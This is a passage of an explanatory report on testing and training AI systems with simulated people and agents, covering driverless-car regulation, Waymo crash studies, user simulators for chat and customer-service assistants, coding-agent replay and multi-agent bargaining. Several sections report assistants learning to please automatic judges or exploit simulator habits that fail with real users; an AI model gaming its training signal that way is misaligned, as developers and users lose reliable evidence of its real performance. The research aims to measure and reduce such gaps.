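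The regulation requires a manufacturer's validation scenarios to be sufficient to ensure that the simulation performs the same way in other scenarios. A well-chosen set may achieve this for a model of braking or radar. For simulated human reactions, the requirement conflicts directly with the Mobileye proof, which shows that success with one driving policy can't ensure success with another. The regulation also allows manufacturers to carry over results from earlier assessments and ties the documentation to each release of the simulation tools, but it doesn't specify what must happen when the driving software changes.

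An assessor could still use the existing text to ask harder questions. It defines validation in terms of the simulation's intended uses, which include testing a new driving policy. It also calls for manufacturers to estimate the uncertainty that comes from their modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different types of model. The self-play planner that Distelzweig and colleagues tested scored much higher among copies of itself than among replayed cars. A gap like that would show an assessor that the result depended heavily on the choice of simulated drivers.

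Regulation 2022/1426 also requires physical tests, including a motorway entry with vehicles approaching from behind at different speeds. These are real vehicles or realistic targets, but the people running the test decide what they do. The tests can show whether the car detects an approaching motorcycle and brakes in time, but not how a motorcyclist who wasn't part of the test would have responded to the merge.

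Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must report serious accidents without delay and submit a yearly report showing that the system's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before its release. The yearly report is the regulation's most direct check on the sim-to-real gap.

The EU has also limited how many cars depend on the original assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), manufacturers have been able to register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would drive for a total of about 5.5 million hours in a year. By the paper's figures, that is enough to test whether they match human drivers on fatal accidents, but far too few hours to show that they are a thousand times safer.

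The 2026 amendment left the credibility assessment unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, the first use for which the Commission considers it appropriate to lift the limit. The maximum speed is 30 km/h. A car that reacts within a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop from that speed in about 17 metres, so it relies less on predicting what people will do.

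### The UN rules

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved a wider framework, made up of two sets of rules, on 24 June 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, and UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, who recognise each other's approvals.

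Regulation 185 will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July that they had six months to do so. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the new rules to take effect within about a month.

The global technical regulation does not bind drivers or manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, says each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and must notify the UN forum if it decides it cannot. Meanwhile, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027.

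Under the UN rules, a car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on fixed tests with pass marks. This lets a manufacturer make a good argument about simulated drivers, but it also leaves much to the assessor's judgment.

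Like the EU rules, the UN rules require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria. They put more emphasis on what other road users might do, and an annex lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes further provisions requiring the manufacturer to explain how it chose its test scenarios and to show that virtual, track and road tests together cover the conditions the car will meet. Foretellix sells software for measuring such coverage, so it has an interest in presenting the requirement as demanding.

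Testing against many kinds of behaviour is useful, but it doesn't show that the simulated behaviour is realistic. A test set may include a pedestrian who steps into the road, a cyclist who swerves and a driver who refuses to give way. To estimate an accident rate, the manufacturer also has to know how often people do these things and how that depends on what the car does.

An older UN rule, Regulation 157 of 2021, uses simulated drivers to set the pass mark for an automated car rather than to represent the people it will meet. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two driver models for three types of motorway event. These models separate preventable situations from unpreventable ones, and the automated system is expected to avoid an accident in the preventable ones. A driver model that reacted too slowly would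 therefore make the test too easy.

The UN groups are already preparing a second phase. In October 2026, the European Commission submitted a list of unresolved questions about credibility and testing. A British paper from September had pointed out that some of Regulation 185's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan has asked for a review of how the rules apply to end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. The reasons for such a model's decisions are hard to see, which makes it harder to judge whether an update might produce an untested manoeuvre. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but described them as a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

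### Simulated crashes and real miles at Waymo

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published evidence from both simulations and roads. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon and colleagues at the company reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and when it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of crashes and made a further 10% less severe.

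One would hope for the first result from software that doesn't speed or run red lights. The second is better evidence of its ability to deal with other people's mistakes. But this kind of simulation relies on assumptions about what the other person would have done once Waymo's car behaved differently. It also starts from crashes that people have had, so it can't reveal a new kind of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

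Road mileage can reveal such crashes, because the other drivers are real. Kusano and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or a death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, although there were few serious crashes and the result depends on how the researchers estimated the human rate.

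The same mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would not have shown that Waymo's cars were less likely to kill someone.

Waymo also updated its software while it was collecting these miles. By the strictest reading of the Mobileye argument, each update should have reset the count. Adding the miles together assumes that successive versions were about equally safe and that people responded to them in much the same way. This is reasonable for small updates, though a sharp rise in crashes after one would count against it. The assumption is weaker in a new city with different driving customs, or once driverless cars are common enough that other drivers have learned how they behave.

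## Chat assistants trained with simulated users

A *user simulator* is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation, so that developers can train or test a chat assistant without recruiting people for every conversation. Simulated people in traffic only have to move realistically, but a user simulator has to reproduce how people write messages, leave things out, change their minds and lose patience. In training, the simulator's habits can shape the assistant that real people later use.

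### The training loop

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained small open models in a loop that is typical of this method:

1. A language model reads a real conversation and summarises what the user wanted, such as a more concise version of a text.
2. The simulator receives this summary and writes the user's first message. The assistant never sees the summary.
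3. The assistant and the simulator take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or each has written five messages.
4. Two other language models, the judges, read the summary and the conversation. Each gives a score from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward.
5. The training program compares several conversations about the same request. It makes the assistant's replies more likely if their conversation scored above the group's average, and less likely if it scored below.

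For example, if four conversations score 5, 6, 6 and 7, the program reinforces the replies in the one that scored 7 and discourages those in the one that scored 5.

In this loop, the user is the environment's transition rule. Write s for the conversation so far, a for the assistant's reply and b for the user's next message. The next state s′ is the old conversation with a and b added, so there is no physics to get wrong. The rule T from the pricing example becomes

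T(s′ | s, a) = q(b | s, a),

where q depends on a because the user reads the reply before answering. A customer-service agent also works with a database, but the developer can copy that software exactly. As in Go, only q is missing. However, users and assistants are not opponents, so the equilibrium guarantee does not apply.

The general bound on simulator error doesn't help either. People can word the same request in countless ways, so a simulator could give the wrong probability to almost every exact message without doing any harm. The differences between simulated and real messages matter only if they change how the assistant should act, and researchers have to find that out by experiment.

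### Comparing simulated customers with people

τ-bench is a widely used test for customer-service agents. The agent works for an airline or a shop, looks up and changes records, and must follow the company's policies. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

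In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks. Three people from separate groups attempted each task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

Their User-Sim Index measures how closely a simulator resembles the people. It is the average of six scores, each out of 100:

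- Style covers features such as the length and politeness of messages.
- Information covers how much the customer reveals at a time.
- Clarification covers how the customer asks questions and expresses doubt.
- Reactions covers anger, accusations and changes of approach.
- Outcomes compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, on tasks grouped by difficulty.
- Ratings compares their answers to a survey about the agent.

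For the first four, the researchers compare a simulator's value M on each feature with the human value H, using 100 × 2·min(M, H)/(M + H). For example, GPT-4o wrote short messages in 1.0% of its turns and people did so in 29.0% of theirs, which gives a score of 6.7. The outcome and rating scores are 100 minus the average gap in percentage points.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
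|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Style and ratings account for about two thirds of the gap between its score and the human score, while outcomes account for only about 4%. A simulator could therefore gain many points by sounding more like a real customer without becoming harder to serve.

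The index also compares averages over all customers. If people are polite in 15% of their messages, a simulator could match that figure by playing the same mildly polite customer every time. The real average might come from a few very polite people and many blunt ones, and an assistant has to deal with both kinds.

### Why simulated customers are easier

Zhou and colleagues say the simulators put the agent in "easy mode". A person might open by asking for help with a return and giving a first name. A simulator often supplies a full name, email address, order number and date at once, so the agent doesn't have to work out what is missing. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. When something went wrong, simulators tended to suggest another approach, while people were more likely to complain.

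The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. With the four models specially trained to imitate users or behave like people, it succeeded less than 63.6% of the time. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM-8B, for instance, sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. A simulator that loses track of the user's goal also lowers the agent's success rate, so a realistic rate can result from two errors that cancel out.

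Asking the simulator to behave more like a person did not fix the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings. Some features moved closer to those of human users, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

The models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones may play even easier customers. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench conversations when Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. They compare this with 63.6% for real users, the same figure Zhou and colleagues obtained with the older GPT-5.2 agent. If that figure comes from Zhou and colleagues' data, part of the gap reflects a better agent. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) avoids this problem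 by reusing the same human conversations and keeping GPT-5.2 as the agent.

The human baseline has weaknesses too. The participants were playing a part, and someone whose own flight is at stake may be less patient or better informed. Their judgments also often differed from the results of the database check. Of the conversations that failed the check, they considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some participants may have missed a wrong entry in the database, but the check also gives no credit for an unexpected solution that satisfies the customer. An agent trained to pass it could therefore learn the wrong behavior even if the simulated customers were perfectly realistic.

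### Changing only the simulator

A simulator that differs from people may still be good for training an assistant, so Suh and colleagues measured the effect on the assistant itself. They trained copies of a three-billion-parameter assistant with different simulators, keeping the judges and the training method the same.

The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. One variant began each conversation with a real person's opening message, and another added personas, such as an impatient user. The fourth simulator was the same language model, trained to predict what users wrote in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and language models. This training is behaviour cloning, the method Carroll and colleagues used to model human cooks.

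They first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of WildChat's public release. The assistant writes the next reply in each, and three language models judge it against a checklist. The second test was a study with 283 people:

| Simulator used in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant on WildBench | Win rate over the untrained assistant with people |
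|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model, real opening message | 59.9% | – |
| Role-playing model with personas | 61.3% | – |
| Model fitted to real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The WildBench results may favour the fitted simulator because its training data and the test conversations come from the same source. WildBench also ends at the assistant's reply, so it cannot show how a conversation would have developed.

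The human study avoids both problems. Each participant chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language, and worked on it with two anonymous assistants for at least five turns. At each turn they picked the reply they preferred, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator beat the untrained one, with a 95% confidence interval of 54.3% to 61.8% for its win rate, and it beat the assistant trained with the role-playing model 57.3% of the time. The interval for the role-playing model's assistant against the untrained one was 46.5% to 54.9%, so training with a role-playing model had no measurable benefit for these participants.

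This is strong evidence that the choice of simulator matters, because nothing else varied, but it is limited to writing tasks and a small assistant. On WildBench, the fitted simulator's advantage over the role-playing one was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points on the checklists, and was not significant in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that solving a problem with one correct answer depends more on the assistant's ability than on how it handles the user.

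Suh and colleagues modeled their fitted simulator on UserLM-8B, which scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and was also trained on WildChat users. This kind of simulator did badly at following a customer's instructions but worked best for training assistants in open-ended writing. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that a resemblance score for one use can't establish whether a simulator is good for another.

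### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

Using a more capable role-playing model did not help significantly. With personas, the original 14-billion-parameter model had produced an assistant that beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time on WildBench. A newer model of the same size gave 60.0%, and one with 32 billion parameters gave 63.3%. Fitted simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, so almost all of the gain from increasing their size came with the largest. Suh and colleagues think a stronger role-player writes more fluently but doesn't behave more like a user, while a larger fitted model captures more of what users do.

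They also tested the trained assistants with simulators that had not trained them. One of these was a second fitted model, built from conversations in a different period with different assistants. The scores are the judges' averages, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing model | Trained with personas | Trained with fitted model |
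|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing model with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted model | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The problem does not show in the top row, just as it did not show in Hanabi self-play scores. The first and last of the trained assistants score almost the same when tested with the role-playing model, but nearly ten points apart when tested with either fitted model. Suh and colleagues also found that the gap between the fitted model's assistant and the one trained on real opening messages widened as conversations with the fitted model grew longer.

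They propose such tests as a practical substitute for studies with people. The assistants ranked in the same order in the human study, which included only two trained assistants, but the size of the gains did not carry over. The assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 12 points higher than the untrained one even with the fitted simulator, yet people had no preference between them. The same judges scored both the training conversations and these tests, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those judges score highly. A gain with an unfamiliar simulator is therefore weak evidence of a gain with people, unless the judging is independent too.

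Policy dependence is also a problem for fitted simulators. The people in the WildChat data were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they may write differently to an assistant that asks more questions or makes different mistakes. The second fitted model's good result is mildly reassuring, because the people in its data had been talking to other assistants. But the assistant also changes during training, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator has to stay realistic throughout.

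### Simulator collapse

*One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) traces failures of this kind to a lack of variety. Language models tend to produce their most typical response far more often than people do, which is known as mode collapse. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes much of it to the human preference data used to train chat models, because people who rate responses favour familiar-sounding text. Giving the model a persona may not overcome mode collapse. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes research in which models kept their assistant-like manner even when playing a persona.

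During training, the assistant learns narrow tactics that exploit the simulator's typical behaviour but fail with other simulators and with people. Yu and colleagues call this *simulator collapse*.

Suppose an assistant raises money for a charity. Half of all people want facts about how the charity spends its money, and the other half want to hear about someone it has helped. If the assistant always recites facts, it persuades 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. If it first asks what the person cares about, it persuades 65% of both. Now suppose that the simulator plays the person who wants facts 95% of the time:

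| Tactic | Success with the simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Always recite facts | 77% | 50% |
| Ask first | 65% | 65% |

Training favors giving facts, which succeeds 77% of the time with the simulator but only 50% of the time with real people. Each simulated message could be realistic, because some people do want facts. The error is in the proportion of simulated users who want them, so nobody would find it by reading conversations one at a time. Longer training makes the problem worse, because the assistant gets more practice at the tactic that works on the simulator and less at the one that works on people.

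The simulator does not need exactly the right proportions, though. Training favors reciting facts only if the simulator plays the person who wants facts more than 75% of the time. A simulator that did so 60% of the time would have the proportions wrong, but training would still lead to the better tactic.

One of Yu and colleagues' remedies, verbalized sampling, increases the variety of the simulator's messages. The developer asks the model for several possible responses, for example five, with a probability for each, and then draws one. A model that almost always writes the same reply when asked for one can often list others when asked for several. The method needs no further training. But the probabilities are the model's estimates of what a user might say, and the method doesn't check them against real users.

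Their other remedy, co-training, trains the assistant with a population of simulators that also keep learning. The partner populations in Overcooked had a similar purpose, but those partners were frozen. The assistant cannot rely on a trick that works on one simulator if it fails on the others or stops working when the simulators change. However, simulators that learn together with an assistant may move away from human behaviour, as self-play did in Diplomacy.

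Yu and colleagues tried both remedies on the benchmarks τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench), CooperBench, and Persuasion for Good, in which one party tries to persuade the other to donate to charity. With simulators held back from training, verbalized sampling raised success by at most 9% over training on a single simulator, and co-training by at most 14%. A study with people found similar improvements, which makes the evidence considerably stronger than a test with more simulators alone.

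The result fits Suh and colleagues' finding that more varied personas made a role-playing simulator a better training partner, though fitting it to real messages helped more. Variety keeps an assistant from relying on one user habit, and human data also let it learn which habits are common. Nobody has yet directly compared co-training with training against a simulator fitted to human data.

### Users who hold back

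Another small experiment suggests that assistants adapt to their training partners. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained two versions of one model on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, one with a 20-billion-parameter model as the customer and the other with a 120-billion-parameter model. After four passes through the training tasks, each version outperformed the other with the customer from its own training, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. Those leads amount to about four and nine conversations out of 102 (34 tasks, three attempts each). Each version was also trained only once, so the pattern could be due to chance.

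The better training partner depended on which customer was used in the test and when training stopped. Changing the model behind a customer changes many things at once, so the main experiments keep the simulator fixed and control how much of its information reaches the agent, which is a cleaner way to study one feature of easy mode. The comparison of model sizes also used simulated customers in its tests, so it doesn't show which training would have worked better with people.

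Phan and colleagues, at Meta and two universities, trained a simulator called MIMESIS to be difficult in more ways. They first trained two versions, with four and nine billion parameters, to continue real conversations from the user's side. They then added data in which people had explained why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply, so that the simulator would produce a private thought before writing.

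From the same data they drew up a list of 13 behaviours, such as judging the assistant by criteria the user hasn't mentioned, gradually changing the request, and refusing to answer a clarifying question. They trained the simulator to show these behaviours in customer-support scenarios. It earned reward for showing the behaviour at a suitable moment, sounding natural and keeping to the facts of the scenario, and lost reward for describing the behaviour instead of showing it.

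Rewarding simulators for qualities such as naturalness is risky. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* cites evidence that simulators trained to satisfy an automatic judge can give lower probability to what people actually wrote. However, on a test that compares whole conversations with human ones, the nine-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS scored 94.0 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5, the best of the models it was compared with, scored 80.6. MIMESIS had its largest advantages in how users reveal information and pace the conversation, the features that make real customers harder to serve.

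Phan and colleagues then froze the simulator and trained an agent with it. A comparison agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. In a third version, a coaching model read the simulator's private thoughts and next message and wrote notes on how the agent could have replied better. These notes guided the agent's training, but the agent doesn't receive any in use. The researchers tested all three in eight environments with nine simulators that had not taken part in training:

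| Training | Average score with nine unfamiliar simulators |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 as the user | 26.10 |
| MIMESIS as the user | 29.54 |
| MIMESIS with coaching notes | 31.09 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS outscored the agent trained with GPT-5.5 under all nine simulators, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. One of the simulators was GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5, so the agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored lower even with a user that probably resembled its training partner. The gain is therefore unlikely to depend on one simulator's quirks.

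But these tests of the trained agents included no people. An assistant trained with Suh and colleagues' role-playing simulator also improved with unfamiliar simulators, but it did not improve with people. There is more reason to think MIMESIS is realistic, and many of its nine test simulators came from other developers. All nine could still be more forthcoming than real customers, though, and similar results across them would not reveal this. The 13 behaviours could also be more common in training than among real users. An agent that expects every user to have hidden criteria may ask ordinary users tiresome questions, and finding out whether it does would require testing it with real users.

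### Replaying a programmer's session

Coding agents, which write and change software for users, have produced many recorded sessions that developers could use for testing. Log replay fails here, as it does in driving, because the recorded user is responding to what the original agent did. If the user objected because that agent saved a change too early, the objection makes no sense when replayed to a new agent that waited.

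*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replaces the recorded messages with a model of what the user wanted. For each outcome the user sought, the model lists what would satisfy the user and what led the user to raise or drop the request. After each turn by the new agent, a language model checks these conditions and writes the user's next message. For instance, a simulated user might object to an early change, but only if the agent makes one.

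Kim and colleagues devised a test of whether simulated users adapt to a different agent. They took 89 real sessions in which the user had objected to something, then told one agent to repeat the actions that had drawn objections and another to avoid them. The agent that avoids them should meet more of the user's goals and need fewer messages. The score is the share of goals met times (r + 1)/(m + 1), where r is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request and m is the number the simulated user sent. An agent that met 80% of the goals after four messages, when the real user had needed five, would score 0.8 × 6/5 = 0.96.

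With SWE-WhatIf, the more careful agent won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With three other simulators it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, not significantly better than chance. One of the three, SWE-Together, could choose when to send the user's recorded messages but could not change their content or order. As with simulated drivers, matching the recording did not guarantee a sensible reaction to something new. When the task was to reproduce what the user wrote in the original session, SWE-Together scored 51.3 out of 100 for similarity, close to SWE-WhatIf's 53.2. But in 96.1% of its replays, it let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in, often because no recorded message fitted the new situation.

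The adaptation test used only simulated users. It assumes that real users would have preferred the careful agent, which is reasonable because they had objected to the other agent's actions. But 66.3% is a modest rate when the two agents differ in exactly the way each user cared about. In 52.2% of replays, SWE-WhatIf users also asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

For two other checks, sixteen users of coding agents supplied their own sessions and read replays of them with three agents. They said that 49% of the simulated messages sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Fourteen changed their ranking of the agents after reading the replays. This shows that the replays were persuasive, but the participants never worked with the agents to find out whether the new rankings were right.

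Kim and colleagues also ranked five models using simulated users and compared the result with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. The two rankings differed on the order of only one of the ten pairs of models. SWE-Together's published ranking differed from Agent Arena on two pairs, but with only five models, a gap of one pair is too small to show which simulator predicts real preferences better.

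Kim and colleagues used the simulator to evaluate agents, not to train them. Its limits would matter more in training, because the simulated user doesn't react to anything for which the recording has no evidence. If a new agent fills the code with comments and the original user never mentioned comments, the simulated user ignores them. An agent could pick up any number of such habits in training without being penalized, and nobody would object until real people used it.

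## AI agents built by different developers

A customer-service agent trained with simulated people may, once in use, have to serve another company's AI agent. The developer can't predict much about the other agent's behavior from recordings of people, and usually can't inspect the other company's model.

In 2020 Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk who studies conflict between AI systems, asked how laboratories would train their systems to deal with systems made by other laboratories. He listed four possibilities:

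1. Each system trains against copies of the other laboratories' agents, perhaps with measures to hide private information.
2. The systems train together in a simulator that every developer can use.
3. Each system trains against copies of itself.
4. Each system trains against a set of counterparts designed to have certain properties.

The replies came in an informal online discussion and were mostly guesses. One participant doubted that laboratories would share copies, because they would guard the code of powerful systems closely. The participant also expected systems to keep learning after deployment, and so to learn from each other directly. Clifton answered that developers could still arrange joint training at that stage, especially for high-stakes encounters that happen too rarely to learn from. The participant agreed this was possible but thought rivals would be suspicious of the proposal.

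Developers might skip the simulator and train on real data alone. Companies have strong reasons to do this in stock trading and social media, which are hard to simulate. But data on a new system are scarce at first and soon become outdated as the system rapidly improves. Developers may also not want their agents to be predictable. If buyers know that a seller's agent accepts any offer above 80, those who would have paid more will offer 81.

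Plentiful data may not be enough either. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* discusses how several models of another agent can fit the same observations. Suppose a supplier's agent has refused every offer below 70. Its costs may be 70, or they may be 50 and the agent is holding out for more. The records would look the same in both cases, but a buyer who threatened to leave might get a price of 60 if the costs were 50, but not if they were 70.

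Training an agent against copies of itself is the easiest of the four options because it requires nothing from rival developers. But two agents trained separately this way can each work perfectly in training and still be unable to reach a deal with each other.

### Two ideas of a fair split

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a simple bargaining game to show how this happens. Two agents each choose plan A or plan B, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The table gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's:

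| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both plans are equilibria, since an agent that switched alone would get 0. Suppose the first agent's developer thinks a fair deal is the one with the highest total. Its agents learn to choose plan A, which gives 5 in total, over plan B, which gives 4. The second agent's developer thinks a fair deal is the one that gives the most to whoever gets less. Its agents learn to choose B, where the lower payoff is 2, over A, where it is 1. Each developer tests its agents with copies of themselves, and the copies agree every time. When the two developers' agents meet, one chooses A, the other chooses B, and both get 0.

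Clifton calls this the equilibrium selection problem. The players in the cooperative games faced a similar problem with the two levers, but neither cared which lever they used. Here the first agent's owner prefers A and the second's prefers B, so each has a reason to hold out for its preferred option.

Tossing a coin to choose the plan would give the first agent 3 on average and the second 1.5. This maximises the product of their average payoffs, which is another reasonable standard of fairness. With the payoffs in the table, reasonable standards lead to different choices. If the payoffs were symmetric, with 3 and 2 under one plan and 2 and 3 under the other, every impartial standard would lead to the coin toss.

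Agents built by different developers may fail to cooperate even when they interact repeatedly. Stastny and colleagues studied agents that follow a cooperative plan and punish a partner that departs from it. Punishment protects an agent against cheats, but an agent trained to expect one cooperative plan also punishes a partner that follows a different one.

Their remedy is an agent that accepts several standards of fairness and looks for one that its partner accepts too. Such agents cooperated significantly more in experiments. However, other developers can exploit this flexibility. If the second agent will accept either plan, the first developer does best by deploying an agent that accepts only A, which earns 4 instead of 2. The second developer can likewise deploy an agent that accepts only B. If both do so, they again earn 0.

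Agents can also fail because they start from different beliefs. Suppose one agent threatens another with a loss of 100 unless it pays 10. Paying makes sense if the threat is more than 10% likely to be serious. The threatening agent assumes that the target will put that chance at 20% and pay, so it commits itself to the threat. The target puts the chance at 5% and refuses. The threatening agent then carries out the threat, which is the worst result for both. Clifton shows that in a simple model of this kind, nobody carries out a threat if both sides start from the same probability.

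One critic thought these were just cases of not knowing one's partner, as with an unfamiliar human. Clifton agreed in part, but pointed out that developers can, in principle, agree beforehand with each other on how their agents will bargain and form beliefs, which they can't do with every person their systems will meet.

### Melting Pot and its successors

A tester without access to rivals' agents can build stand-ins for them, which is Clifton's fourth option. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests built this way at DeepMind. It gives the example of a carmaker that does not know whether its driverless cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars.

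Each test combines a *substrate*, meaning the map, objects and rules, with a *background population* of agents trained by the testers. Developers can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but not with the background population. The original version has 21 substrates for two to sixteen players and about 85 tests. The agents under test are the majority in *resident* mode and the minority in *visitor* mode, where they may have to adapt to the background population's conventions. A third mode fills every player slot with copies of one agent to test what would happen if everyone behaved like it.

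The testers train the background agents with reinforcement learning, which saves a lot of manual work. In the game Clean Up, for example, players gather berries that stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and one background agent cleans the river only while others are cleaning too.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms. In games that were not purely competitive, they also trained a version of each algorithm in which all the players shared their rewards. Many agents did well in training but poorly with unfamiliar players. In Stag Hunt, where cooperation is rewarded only if the partner also cooperates, two of the algorithms reached similar training scores with shared and individual rewards. But with unfamiliar players, the agents trained on shared rewards scored closer to random. They had met only cooperators in training, so agents that did not cooperate could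 exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained on shared rewards did significantly better than random.

A high score in Melting Pot is evidence that an agent can cope with the background agents DeepMind thought of, but another company's product may behave in ways those agents do not. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also assumes that the tested agents already know the substrate, whereas a commercial agent may meet an unfamiliar partner on a website it has never used. Akbir warns in *Why multi-agent safety is important* that searching for the most harmful counterparts instead will probably produce completely uncooperative agents, which may be unrealistic if real agents cooperate at least partly.

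Researchers later turned Melting Pot into a contest for reinforcement learning agents, and the 2024 Concordia Contest applied the same idea to agents based on language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. The agents haggled over fruit, arranged to meet friends at a pub, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played social games on a reality show. The final tests used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, and the best submissions also played with one another.

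The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, and lower by a similar amount in those that called for negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

These scores are weak evidence of how current products would perform. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code around it. This made the contest fair and cheap to enter, but it removed the differences between developers' models. Several participants also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, so the low average may be partly due to overfitting.

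### When language models from different developers meet

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) paired models from different companies in a small guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. Alice can turn a lamp on or leave it off at no penalty, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The pair gains 10 points if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

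"Lamp on means cat" and "lamp on means dog" are equally good conventions. If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability p, signalling is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average. Removing the wall is always worth 10 − 5 = 5, so signalling is better only if p is above 75%. Two strangers have no basis for that much confidence.

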